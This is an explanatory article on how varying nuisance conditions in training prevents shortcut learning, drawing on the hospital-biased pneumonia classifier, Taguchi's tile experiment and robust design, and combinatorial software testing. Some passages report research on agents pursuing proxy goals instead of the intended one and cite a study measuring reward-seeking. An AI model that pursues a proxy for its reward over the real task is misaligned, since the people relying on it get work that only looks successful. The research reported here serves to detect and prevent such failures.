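# Varying nuisance conditions in training to prevent environment-specific shortcuts

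## Shortcuts, nuisance factors and why varying them can help

A machine-learning system learns from examples or practice drawn from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, one simulator or prompts in one format. If details of these sources stay fixed during training, or correlate with the right answer, the system can come to depend on them and then fail where they differ. One remedy is to vary the details deliberately. Industrial statisticians have done this since the 1950s to make products robust. Machine-learning researchers do it under names such as domain randomization, in which they draw the parameters of a simulator or other training environment at random.

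### A pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

One well-documented case of the problem comes from radiology. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and a network of providers in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

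A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new patients from those two systems but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Further checks provided the explanation. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital helped considerably in predicting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined test set. Within a single hospital, where that knowledge doesn't help, the trained model scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. It could use the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but it didn't need to. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average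 of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease, using training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The stronger the link, the higher the model scored on the training hospitals and the lower it scored elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases. Mount Sinai's labels were also more liberal than the others, which may account for part of its high original rate. Neither problem explains the pattern in the engineered training sets.

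### The vocabulary

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on a body of examples or tasks. Deployment comes afterwards, when people use the model on cases that nobody selected for training. The X-ray classifier handles one image at a time, but many systems, such as robots and game-playing programs, act repeatedly. Engineers often train these by reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards for how well those actions serve the task (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*). The agent's policy is the trained rule that turns observations into actions. The environment is everything the policy acts on and gets observations and rewards from. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

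A nuisance factor is a feature of the setup that can change without changing what counts as doing the task well. (The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi distinguished such "noise factors" from control factors, which a designer can fix.) The metal token in the corner of the film is a nuisance factor because it doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia. A shortcut is a strategy that succeeds in training by relying on a nuisance factor and fails when that factor changes.

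*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each be used to tell the original stars from the moons, so testing on more pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned. For the same reason, the pneumonia model's problem did not show in its score of 0.931.

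A shortcut does harm only when the cue goes with success in training, the learner can detect the cue, and the cue later changes. The engineered hospital cohorts show how much the link between cue and success matters. Detection matters because a model cannot use a cue it cannot extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and Fel, 2023) found that a network's use of a feature depends both on how reliably the feature indicates the label and on how easily the network can extract it. A network can therefore rely on a less reliable cue instead of a more reliable one that is harder to extract.

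Medical images contain many cues that a network can use to identify their source. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took four public collections of chest X-rays, cropped every image to the lungs and blacked out the two top corners, where most of the machine markings are. A network still identified the source collection with about 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was given only one-pixel outlines of the organs, its accuracy was about 89%. Microscope slides also contain such cues. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the medical centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of ten large pathology models.

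*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, states explicitly that being able to read a cue off a model's internal representation does not show that the model relies on it. When a model does rely on a cue, this may go unnoticed as long as the cue still predicts the condition. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The tubes are common in archive images of the condition, so a model that relies on tubes could do well on archive images from many hospitals. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients it is meant to find, because nobody has inserted their tubes yet.

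### What training can and cannot tell apart

A short calculation shows the basic mechanism. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for an episode in which it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, and that following some cue leads to the goal in a share *p* of training episodes.

- Following the goal earns 1 on average.
- Following the cue earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.
- The difference is 1 − *p*.

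Reward can separate the two policies only through that difference. They differ in one episode out of ten at *p* = 0.9, and in one out of a thousand at *p* = 0.999. At *p* = 1 they earn the same reward, so there is no pressure towards the goal, however long training continues. Which policy emerges then depends on which is easier for the algorithm to learn. This was the case with the stars and moons, and with a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, which was always on the right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this agent alongside the pneumonia classifier. Varying the nuisance factor lowers *p*, which creates a difference in reward that training can act on.

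A small gap may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using α for the share of training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward (1 − *p* in the simple case above). In practice, training stops at a policy whose average reward is within some ε of the highest achievable. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly is still within that margin. This shows only that training could end at such a policy, so they also ran experiments in which a simulated mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner. When mazes were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of them had the cheese somewhere else. A second game, about keys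 and chests, had a similar threshold. In a third, where a dish usually marked the cheese, about 1% was enough.

So the usual advice to "add some variation" leaves out how much is needed, which differs even among three simple maze games. The same researchers also tried making rare cases count for more. During training, their algorithm kept selecting mazes in which the current policy fell furthest short of the best achievable reward. In the corner game, mice trained this way went to the cheese even when only 1% of the mazes in the original mixture had the cheese away from the corner. The method could not help if the mixture contained no such maze and the algorithm could not create one.

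The calculation also favours the goal by assuming that following it always earns a reward of 1. If the relevant evidence is hard to read and following the goal earns only some *q* below 1, the difference becomes *q* − *p*, which can be negative, meaning the shortcut earns more. Something like this seems to have happened with the X-rays, where the hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861, higher than the trained model achieved inside either hospital. The comparison is loose because an AUC is not an average reward. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that models tend to rely on shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. A learner can also use both, which is presumably how the joint model reached an AUC of 0.931.

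Varying a nuisance factor only helps if the variation is unrelated to the right answer. In a choice between two options, a cue that agrees with the goal half the time carries no information, but one that never agrees is as useful as one that always does, since the learner can do the opposite. The aim is therefore to make the cue independent of the goal, not to minimize *p*. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained disease classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added images from a second, and tested on both hospitals. In 43% of the settings, adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy on the worst-classified of four groups (the sick and the healthy at each hospital), even though the test included that hospital. A model trained on two hospitals with different disease rates can use the hospital to help predict who is sick, which a model trained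 on only one cannot do. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose on the patients whom a guess from the hospital alone would classify correctly and fell on the rest, which is what reliance on the hospital would produce. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same disease rate often helped, though not always.

### Nuisance factors and the task itself

Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, but a landbird photographed at a lake is still a landbird, so the background is a nuisance factor. If the task were to sort the birds by the habitat they are in, the background would determine the answer and the bird's own features would be the nuisance. A practical test is to imagine changing only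 the factor and see whether the right answer changes. If it does, training a model to ignore that factor makes the model worse at the task.

A hospital is not purely a nuisance factor. Its scanner is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but its patients may really be sicker. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to treat all sites alike can remove a genuine shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or do both. It therefore helps to vary the narrowest factor available, such as the scanner rather than the hospital. The review describes ScanGen, a method that used the same tissue specimens digitised on different scanners, so that only the scanner changed. In predictions for EGFR, a cancer-related gene, the AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.768 and the variability of predictions across scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and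 scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise reports better robustness across medical centres for every pathology model tested, with comparatively small changes in how well the models separated the diagnostic classes.

### Which factors, what test, how much coverage

Anyone using variation as a remedy has to decide which factors to vary, how to find out whether a system depends on them, and how much of the range of conditions to cover.

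Choosing which factors to vary is hard because the people who build a system often do not notice beforehand which differences it can detect. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones with 100% accuracy. They discovered only by going through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

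To detect dependence on a shortcut, one can test in a new place, as with Indiana, or change a single cue and nothing else. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Spurious Tool Use*, using a language model that could search the web and run code. They trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, adding an irrelevant tag that resembled a web-index reference to the factual questions only. They then gave the model school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so checking only the answers would not have revealed the dependence.

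The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about negative results. The model developed no comparable habit when the mathematics problems carried tags suggesting computer code. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the model having learned to search well but made little progress on the mathematics. A system that passes such a test early in training could therefore fail it later, once it is more competent.

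How much to cover depends partly on the number of possible combinations. Each value of a factor is a level, and each complete combination of levels is a setting. Ten factors make 1,024 settings with two levels each, and 9,765,625 with five. Varying one factor at a time requires far fewer settings, but it misses interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, a classifier might work on images from an unfamiliar scanner and on images with inverted colours, but fail on an image that has both.

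## Taguchi's tile experiment and the crossed array

Engineers can also use interactions. In 1953 the Japanese tile maker Ina Seito had a kiln that produced tiles of uneven size. The company solved the problem by finding a clay recipe that was less sensitive to where a tile sat during firing, and left the kiln unchanged.

The firm loaded unfired tiles onto wagons and sent them through a long, expensive imported tunnel kiln. Mullins (1991) says the kiln came from West Germany and cost $2 million, while Kawamura (河村, 2013), in *パラメータ設計における統計数理的方法論の開発*, says it came from Italy. Burners heated the kiln from outside, so tiles near the outer walls got hotter and shrank more than tiles in the middle. Ordinary quality control would have removed the cause, but a new kiln cost too much, according to *What is a Taguchi design (also called an orthogonal array)?*, a guide from the statistics software company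 Minitab.

Genichi Taguchi, who worked at a government telecommunications laboratory and advised companies on their experiments, changed the clay instead. Kawamura reports that the experiment varied seven ingredients, including the clay, several kinds of stone and additives. Seven ingredients at three levels each allow 2,187 recipes, and the experiment used 27 of them. Tatebayashi and Nagata (2021), in *Consideration of Taguchi Method for Kototsukuri-Shihou*, add that it also treated position in the kiln as a factor, with seven positions, which makes 189 combinations of recipe and position. The engineers compared the size, warping and gloss of the tiles across positions to find ingredients that changed how much position mattered. They found one additive that did, which Minitab identifies as lime. With more lime in the clay, the tiles varied less with the temperature of the kiln, although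 the kiln still heated as unevenly as before.

The British statistician Ronald Fisher had already argued in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) that varying the other conditions of an experiment, rather than holding them constant, gives its conclusion a wider basis. Fisher's followers mostly wanted to know which treatment did best on average, while Taguchi wanted to reduce how much the results differed between conditions.

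### Inner and outer arrays

Over the next two decades Taguchi developed this into a general method, which he called parameter design and Western engineers call robust design. It starts by separating control factors, such as the share of lime in the clay, from noise factors, such as a tile's place in the kiln. Nobody controls the noise factors in normal use, but engineers can set them during an experiment.

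The engineers then write two lists of settings, an inner array for the control factors and an outer array for the noise factors. They test every row of the inner array under every row of the outer one, a design called a crossed array, which takes *m* × *n* tests for *m* inner rows and *n* outer rows. Because they test every recipe under the same conditions, no recipe can look steady just because its conditions were easier.

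The inner array is usually a small, balanced selection from all the possible settings. The one Taguchi recommended most, L18, has 18 rows and room for eight factors, one with two levels and seven with three. A complete list for those factors would have 2 × 3⁷ = 4,374 rows. In L18, every combination of levels for any two factors appears equally often, a property called strength 2. So when engineers average the results from all the rows that share one level of a factor, the levels of each other factor are equally represented. *Quality Control, Robust Design and the Taguchi Method* (1989) describes how AT&T Bell Laboratories used an 18-row array in 1980 to improve the manufacture of computer chips. Researchers have since trained language-model agents under an 18-setting design.

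### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tiles should be 150 mm wide and that engineers test two recipes at two positions.

| | Middle of kiln | Near the wall | Mean | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 152 mm | 148 mm | 150 mm | 8 mm² | 34.5 dB |
| Recipe B | 149.5 mm | 148.5 mm | 149 mm | 0.5 mm² | 46.5 dB |

The last column is a measure that Taguchi introduced in the 1970s, so the engineers did not have it in 1953. For a quantity with a target value, the measure is 10 log₁₀(mean² / variance), in decibels, and higher is better. Recipe B scores 12 decibels higher, so its variance relative to the square of its mean is about 16 times smaller.

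Recipe A has the right average, while recipe B's average is 1 mm short. Taguchi advises choosing B anyway and then correcting the mean with another factor that changes the size of all the tiles in proportion. Using a slightly larger mould to scale the tiles by 150/149 gives sizes of about 150.5 and 149.5 mm and leaves the ratio unchanged.

This order follows from Taguchi's use of squared distance from the target to measure the cost of poor quality. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues show in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* that the average cost is proportional to the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the target. (The variance here divides by the number of tiles, so it is half the figure in the table.) Recipe A costs 4 + 0 = 4. Recipe B costs 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 before the correction and about 0.25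 after it. Engineers can usually find a way to shift the mean, but factors that reduce the spread are harder to find.

The improvement comes entirely from an interaction between recipe and position. If the two did not interact, switching to recipe B would move both tiles by the same amount, to 151 and 147 mm, and the gap of 4 mm would remain. Asilahijani, Steiner and MacKay (2009), in *Reducing Variation in an Existing Process with Robust Parameter Design*, write the general case as

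Y = β₀ + β₂x + (β₁ + β₃x)Z + R

where Y is the output, x the control factor, Z the noise factor and R everything else that varies. For the tiles, let x be 0 for recipe A and 1 for recipe B, and let Z be −1 in the middle of the kiln and +1 near the wall. Then

size = 150 − x − (2 − 1.5x)Z

which reproduces all four numbers in the table. Changing the recipe reduces the multiplier on Z from 2 to 0.5, although Z itself varies as much as ever. The 1.5 is the interaction (β₃). If it were zero, no choice of x would make position matter less.

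### Choosing the noise factors

Engineers look for noise factors in how and where customers will use the product (temperature and humidity, for instance), in wear over time, and in differences between manufactured units. The list can grow long, and most of the factors on it may not matter. Asilahijani and colleagues point out that if one noise factor contributes as much to the spread of the output as all other causes together, removing its influence completely would lower the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by only about 30%. If it contributes half as much as the others, the largest possible reduction is about 10%.

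An experiment on car gears shows how much effort a poor choice can waste. The gears warped during heat treatment, some far more than others. In a brainstorming session, the production team picked five control factors, including the temperature of the oil that cools the gears. They also picked three noise factors: which of two furnace tracks a gear travelled along, whether its teeth were slightly too big or too small before treatment, and which way up it lay in the basket. The team ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations of control settings under all eight combinations of noise settings, measuring 128 gears.

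Asilahijani and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that turning a gear over changed the measure of warping by about 14.4 units on average, compared with 0.8 for furnace track and 1.4 for tooth size. Tooth size had taken the most work to include, because the team had to measure and sort the gears before heating them. Dropping tooth size and furnace track would have cut the outer array from eight rows to two, and the experiment from 128 gears to 32.

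The experiment didn't find much of a remedy either. Among the control factors, only the oil temperature clearly interacted with which way up a gear lay. In the fitted model, turning a gear over made a difference of about 16.1 units in the hotter oil and 12.7 in the cooler oil. Removing the remaining difference would have required an oil temperature far outside the range tested, which other constraints ruled out. A crossed array can find a robust setting only if one exists within the practical range of the control factors.

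For a process that is already running, Asilahijani and colleagues recommend first plotting the output against each suspected cause during normal production. This takes little effort, and would have shown that furnace track and tooth size hardly mattered. A team designing a new product has no production to observe, so it has to rely more on judgement.

If the levels of a noise factor are too close together, the experiment misses part of the factor's effect, and if they are too far apart, the results do not carry over to normal production. Asilahijani and colleagues suggest using the two ends of the range seen in regular production. *Taguchi Analysis*, a critical account of the method, describes a narrower convention. Two-level factors are set one standard deviation either side of the mean, and three-level factors are set at the mean and about 1.22 standard deviations (the square root of 1.5)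 either side of it. Both choices give the levels the same variance as the factor has in real life. Wider levels make an effect easier to detect but exaggerate how much variation customers will see.

Setting noise factors on purpose also takes fewer tests than making several items at each control setting, letting conditions vary by themselves and measuring the spread. Taguchi had used the latter method in an experiment on sealing light bulbs in India, with four bulbs per setting. Small samples give poor estimates of spread. With *n* items, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is roughly the true value divided by √(2(*n* − 1)). For eight items, that is 27%, too much to distinguish a recipe that reduces variation by a fifth from one that does nothing. Letting conditions vary by themselves has the advantage that experimenters don't need to know what the noise factors are, provided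 they vary during the test.

The tile experiment falls between these approaches. Taguchi chose the positions deliberately, but position was a proxy for temperature and for anything else that varied within the kiln.

#### Compounding noise factors

Outer arrays grow quickly with the number of noise factors. At two levels each, three factors make eight rows and six make 64. Engineers often reduce the array to two rows, however many factors there are, by compounding the factors into two extreme settings. One setting has every factor at the level that lowers the output, and the other has every factor at the level that raises it. A recipe that gives similar results at both extremes should also do so in between.

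Compounding works only if the engineers know whether each noise factor makes tiles bigger or smaller, and if that direction is the same for every recipe. Suppose that heat and damp both make tiles smaller with the current recipe, so the engineers choose "hot and damp" and "cool and dry" as their extremes. They then try a new recipe with which heat takes 2 mm off a tile and cold adds 2 mm, while damp adds 2 mm and dryness takes 2 mm off. The effects cancel out at both extremes, so the new recipe looks perfectly robust. But its tiles are 4 mm too small on a hot, dry day and 4 mm too big on a cool, damp day, and the engineers tested neither combination. The danger is greatest when the recipes differ most in how they respond to noise, which is also when robust design has most to offer.

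### The dispute over the ratio

American statisticians took up Taguchi's methods in the early 1980s, and many liked his aims better than his techniques. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, which accompanies a textbook on experimental design, describes his philosophy as sound but his methods as often inefficient and sometimes ineffective.

Much of the argument was about the signal-to-noise ratio. As León, Shoemaker and Kackar observed in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* (1987), Taguchi's stated goal was to minimise the average squared distance from the target, but in practice he maximised the ratio. The two lead to the same choice if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. Call the proportion *c*, the mean *m* and the target *T*. The average squared distance is then

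(*m* − *T*)² + *c*²*m*²

which is smallest when *m* = *T*/(1 + *c*²), where it equals *T*²*c*²/(1 + *c*²). That minimum shrinks as *c* shrinks, and a small *c* is the same thing as a high ratio. It therefore makes sense to find the recipe with the highest ratio and adjust the mean afterwards.

If the spread does not depend on the mean, this reasoning fails. A recipe that averages 180 mm with a standard deviation of 1.1 mm has a ratio of 44.3 decibels, while one that averages 150 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm has a ratio of 43.5. The first recipe has the higher ratio, but trimming 30 mm off each of its tiles to bring them down to size leaves their standard deviation at 1.1 mm, so they are the worse product. The statistician George Box, one of Taguchi's best-known critics, noted that data with very different means and variances can produce the same ratio. He wanted analysts to check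 how the spread and mean were related in their own data before choosing a measure.

There are two common alternatives. Engineers can analyse the mean and the spread separately, which lets them see when a factor improves one but worsens the other. They can also fit a formula like the one above directly to the individual measurements, which Asilahijani and colleagues consider probably the best option. When there are several noise factors, a ratio or a variance combines their effects, as Kawamura points out, but the fitted formula shows which noise factor each recipe is sensitive to.

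Taguchi's ratios for quantities that should be as small or as large as possible drew heavier criticism. The ratio for quantities that should be small is −10 log₁₀ of the average of *y*². That average is the squared mean plus the variance, so a change in the ratio may have nothing to do with robustness. The two sides ended up fairly close on this point. Tatebayashi and Nagata report that these ratios were added to the method after Taguchi's 1980 visit to America, because engineers there worked with data on defects and strength. Taguchi argued against using such data, and Japanese engineers have hardly used the ratios since the 1990s.

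Some mistakes came from how practitioners tested for significance. In a 1985 experiment on the plastic casing of speedometer cables, which shrank and made the cables noisy, the analyst judged 15 effects from 16 settings. He used the seven smallest to estimate random error and compared the other eight with it, and all eight seemed to matter. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* repeats the procedure on 15 random numbers, where no real effect exists, and five of the eight largest come out as significant. Using the smallest effects to estimate random error makes the rest look large. Box's reanalysis of the cable data picked out two main factors, which the original analyst had also ranked highest.

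### The dispute over the number of tests

The other main complaint was that crossed arrays are large. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* illustrates this with an experiment on how firmly a rubber-like connector grips a nylon tube in a car engine. The inner array had nine rows and covered four control factors with three levels each. The outer array had eight rows and covered three noise factors (the time, temperature and humidity of storage before the test). Crossing them required 72 tests. Even with that many, the experiment could not separate the interactions between control factors from the effects of single ones, because they changed together within the nine rows, which statisticians call aliasing. The network that sorted stars from moons had the same problem, since shape and location changed together in all its training pictures.

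A combined array puts control and noise factors in a single list of settings. Welch and colleagues (1990) and Shoemaker, Tsui and Wu (1991) were among its early advocates. For the connector, 32 tests with two levels per factor would be enough to estimate the effect of every control factor and all its interactions with the noise factors. Comparing this with 72 tests slightly favors the combined array, because two levels cannot show whether an effect is curved. The textbook's solution is to check for curvature later, and only in the factors that turn out to matter.

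Defenders of the crossed array can fairly reply that the number of tests can be a poor guide to their cost. In the gear experiment, the eight gears for each control setting went through the furnace in two baskets, so 128 gears took only 32 baskets. In a tile kiln, one firing covers every position. Changing the recipe is the expensive part, and an extra row in the outer array may cost almost nothing. The critics have the stronger case in industries such as aerospace, where each test may use up a costly part.

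A combined array also saves tests by assuming that certain interactions are negligible. The 32-test plan for the connector works if interactions among three or more factors are small; otherwise, the analysis can attribute an effect to the wrong cause. With a crossed array, engineers can compare how much each recipe's results vary across the chosen conditions without first deciding which interactions exist. They still need assumptions to predict how a recipe outside the inner array would behave.

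*Taguchi's parameter design* (Nair, Abraham and colleagues, 1992) is a panel discussion of these issues in the statistics journal *Technometrics*, with a panel that included Box and many other leading figures. One panellist, Lorenzen, described an example that gives some support to both sides. According to *Taguchi Analysis*, a follow-up experiment with the same number of runs, but arranged to separate more of the interactions, confirmed the setting that the first experiment had picked as best and also found an improvement of 30%.

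Many companies reported good results with Taguchi's methods, and his supporters often answered criticism by saying that the methods work. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* argues that changing one factor at a time also works sometimes, and that most of the successes came from industries with little experience of designed experiments. Almost any systematic plan would have improved on what those industries did before, so their successes don't show that Taguchi's methods work better than the statisticians' alternatives.

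Some confirmation tests were also weaker than they looked. The connector team chose a combination of control levels that was not among its nine rows, so it ran five more tests on that combination and reported good results. All five used the shorter storage time, lower temperature and lower humidity, which was one of the eight noise settings. The tests could therefore confirm that the grip was firm under those conditions, but not that it stayed firm when they changed.

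### From recipes to policies

Robust design and training under varied conditions have much the same mathematical form. In *Targeted Variance Reduction*, Miller and Mak (2024) state the modern version of Taguchi's problem as finding the control settings *x* that maximise the average of *f*(*x*, Θ), where *f* is performance and Θ is the noise conditions, which follow a specified probability distribution. Domain randomization tries to maximise the same average, with *x* as the policy's parameters, *f* as the reward for an episode and Θ as the environment.

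| Robust design | Training |
|---|---|
| Recipe | Policy |
| Kiln position | Environment |
| Outer array | Set of training environments |
| Closeness to the target size | Reward |
| Confirmation test | Test in environments not used for training |

Training also needs an interaction, because varying the environment can help only if some of the policies that training could reach depend less on the nuisance factor than others do, just as some tile recipes have to be less sensitive to position. Keeping track of which conditions produced which result also helps. Miller and Mak tried a search method that treated changes in the noise conditions as random error, and it did badly on a test problem where the best control setting varied greatly with the noise.

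Taguchi's method and training on average reward differ in how they treat uneven performance. A policy that earns 1 in nine environments and 0 in the tenth averages 0.9, so training on the average favors it over a policy that earns 0.85 in all ten. Taguchi's squared loss is also averaged, but it penalizes large misses disproportionately. Training can do something similar if its designers change the reward or, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their mazes, give extra weight to the cases where the policy falls furthest short.

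A robust design must still respond to some inputs. In his later work Taguchi added a third kind of factor, the signal factor, which is an input the output is supposed to follow. One early study of this kind examined the steering of Isuzu trucks, where turning the wheel should change the truck's direction. Engineers test each design at several levels of the signal and under different noise conditions. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes 10 log₁₀(β²/σ²), where β is how strongly the output follows the signal and σ² is the variance left over. A truck that never turned would be consistent but would score very badly, because β would be zero. For the mouse in the maze, the location of the cheese is the signal, so the training mazes have to vary it while making sure that no corner reliably indicates where it is.

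Training differs from Taguchi's experiment in how it searches. His engineers compared 27 recipes, fixed in advance by the array. All the tiles went through the same kiln, and the outer array covered only their positions in it. A recipe that relied on something else about that factory, such as its water, could have done well in the experiment and failed elsewhere, but only by chance. Suppose one candidate in a thousand gets a higher score by relying on a condition that the outer array holds constant. A set of 27 recipes chosen without regard to this has about a 3% chance of including at least one such candidate, while a million would include about a thousand. An optimiser adjusting millions of parameters also keeps moving towards whatever scores higher, rather than picking candidates at random. If relying on the constant condition is the easiest way to raise the score, training tends to produce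 a model that relies on it.

Unlike clay, a policy can also learn a separate response for each environment if its observations reveal which one it is in. Good results in seven environments may then come from seven separate solutions that don't work in an eighth. Tile shrinkage changes gradually with heat, so engineers who have measured tiles in the middle of a kiln and near the wall can make a reasonable guess about the tiles in between. The same kind of guess is less reliable for a policy, because its behaviour can change abruptly from one environment to the next.

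## Software failures and how many combinations need covering

Ordinary software can also change its behaviour abruptly. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing the two conditions separately would have missed the fault. In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, began counting how many conditions have to coincide before a program fails. If the number is usually small, testers can cover the combinations that matter without trying every combination.

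### What the failure reports showed

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) brings together results for six kinds of software. To get these results, researchers read failure reports and worked out how many factors had to take particular values at the same time to trigger each failure.

| Software | One factor | Two | Three | Four or more | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
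| Recalled medical devices | 66% | 31% | 2% | 1% | 4 |
| Web browser (Mozilla) | 29% | 47% | 19% | 5% | 6 |
| Web server (Apache) | 42% | 28% | 19% | 11% | 6 |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 45% | 25% | 13% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 53% (one or two) | | 21% | 26% | 5 |

Researchers planted the errors in the last row, while the others arose naturally. A separate collection of 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker put a system out of service typically involved even fewer factors. A single factor triggered 93% of them, and none needed more than three.

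Testing every pair of values would therefore have exposed 97% of the medical-device failures but only 62% of the network security software failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors where failures would be serious, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

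The counts have some weaknesses. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, point out that only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so a few of the high numbers may be too high. The records probably also underrepresent failures that need many conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions to coincide will seldom happen and may be impossible to reproduce, so it is less likely to end up in a usable report. Six is the largest number in these records, but other failures may need more.

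The way people write programs may partly explain the rule. In 7,685 decision points from aircraft software, 74% of the conditions tested a single variable and 94% tested one or two, though one tested 19. Failures usually need more factors than a single condition tests, because a program may reach a faulty line only after passing several decision points in a row. A neural network is not built from short written conditions, so there is less reason to expect the rule to hold for it.

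### Full designs, fractions and confounding

A full factorial design tests every setting, which means all 1,024 for ten two-level factors and 10²⁰ for 20 factors with ten levels each. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen part of the full list. The smallest interesting case has three on-off switches and uses four of the eight possible settings:

| Setting | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
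|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For any two switches, all four combinations of off and on appear once. The drawback of testing only half the settings is that C is on exactly when A and B differ. Suppose a system scores 2 points when A and B differ and 0 when they match, and C has no effect. The four scores are 0, 2, 2 and 0. The average is 2 with C on and 0 with C off, so an analyst would conclude that C matters. This is confounding, also called aliasing, which limited the connector experiment. An analyst or a policy in training can separate the two explanations only with settings from the other half of the list, such as all three switches on.

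### Orthogonal arrays and the Rao bound

The four settings form an orthogonal array of strength 2. In an array of strength *t*, for any *t* factors, every combination of their levels appears equally often, so if each factor has *v* levels, the number of settings must be a multiple of *v*ᵗ.

Higher strength removes more confounding but requires many more settings. At strength 2, the effects of single factors are separate from one another, but an interaction between two factors can still be mistaken for the effect of a third, as it was with the switches. Strength 3 prevents that, but the interactions of two different pairs of factors can still be confused with each other. Strength 4 prevents that too. For ten two-level factors, the smallest arrays without repeated rows have 12 settings at strength 2, 24 at strength 3 and 128 at strength 4, according to *Simplicity conditions for binary orthogonal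 arrays* (2022).

The minimum of 12 settings follows from a lower bound that the statistician C. R. Rao proved in 1947. His bound extends a result for strength 2, which *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* (2017) credits to Plackett and Burman. If the two levels of each factor are written as +1 and −1, a design with *N* settings turns each factor into a column of *N* numbers. In a balanced design, any two factors have the same sign in half the settings and opposite signs in the other half, so multiplying their columns entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Such columns are called orthogonal. A column of ones is also orthogonal to every factor's column, because each factor is at each level in half the settings. So *k* factors produce *k* + 1 columns, all orthogonal to one another. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) states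 that at most *N* columns of length *N* can be orthogonal to one another, so *N* must be at least *k* + 1.

A factor with *v* levels needs *v* − 1 columns to describe it, so the general bound for strength 2 is

*N* ≥ 1 + *k*(*v* − 1)

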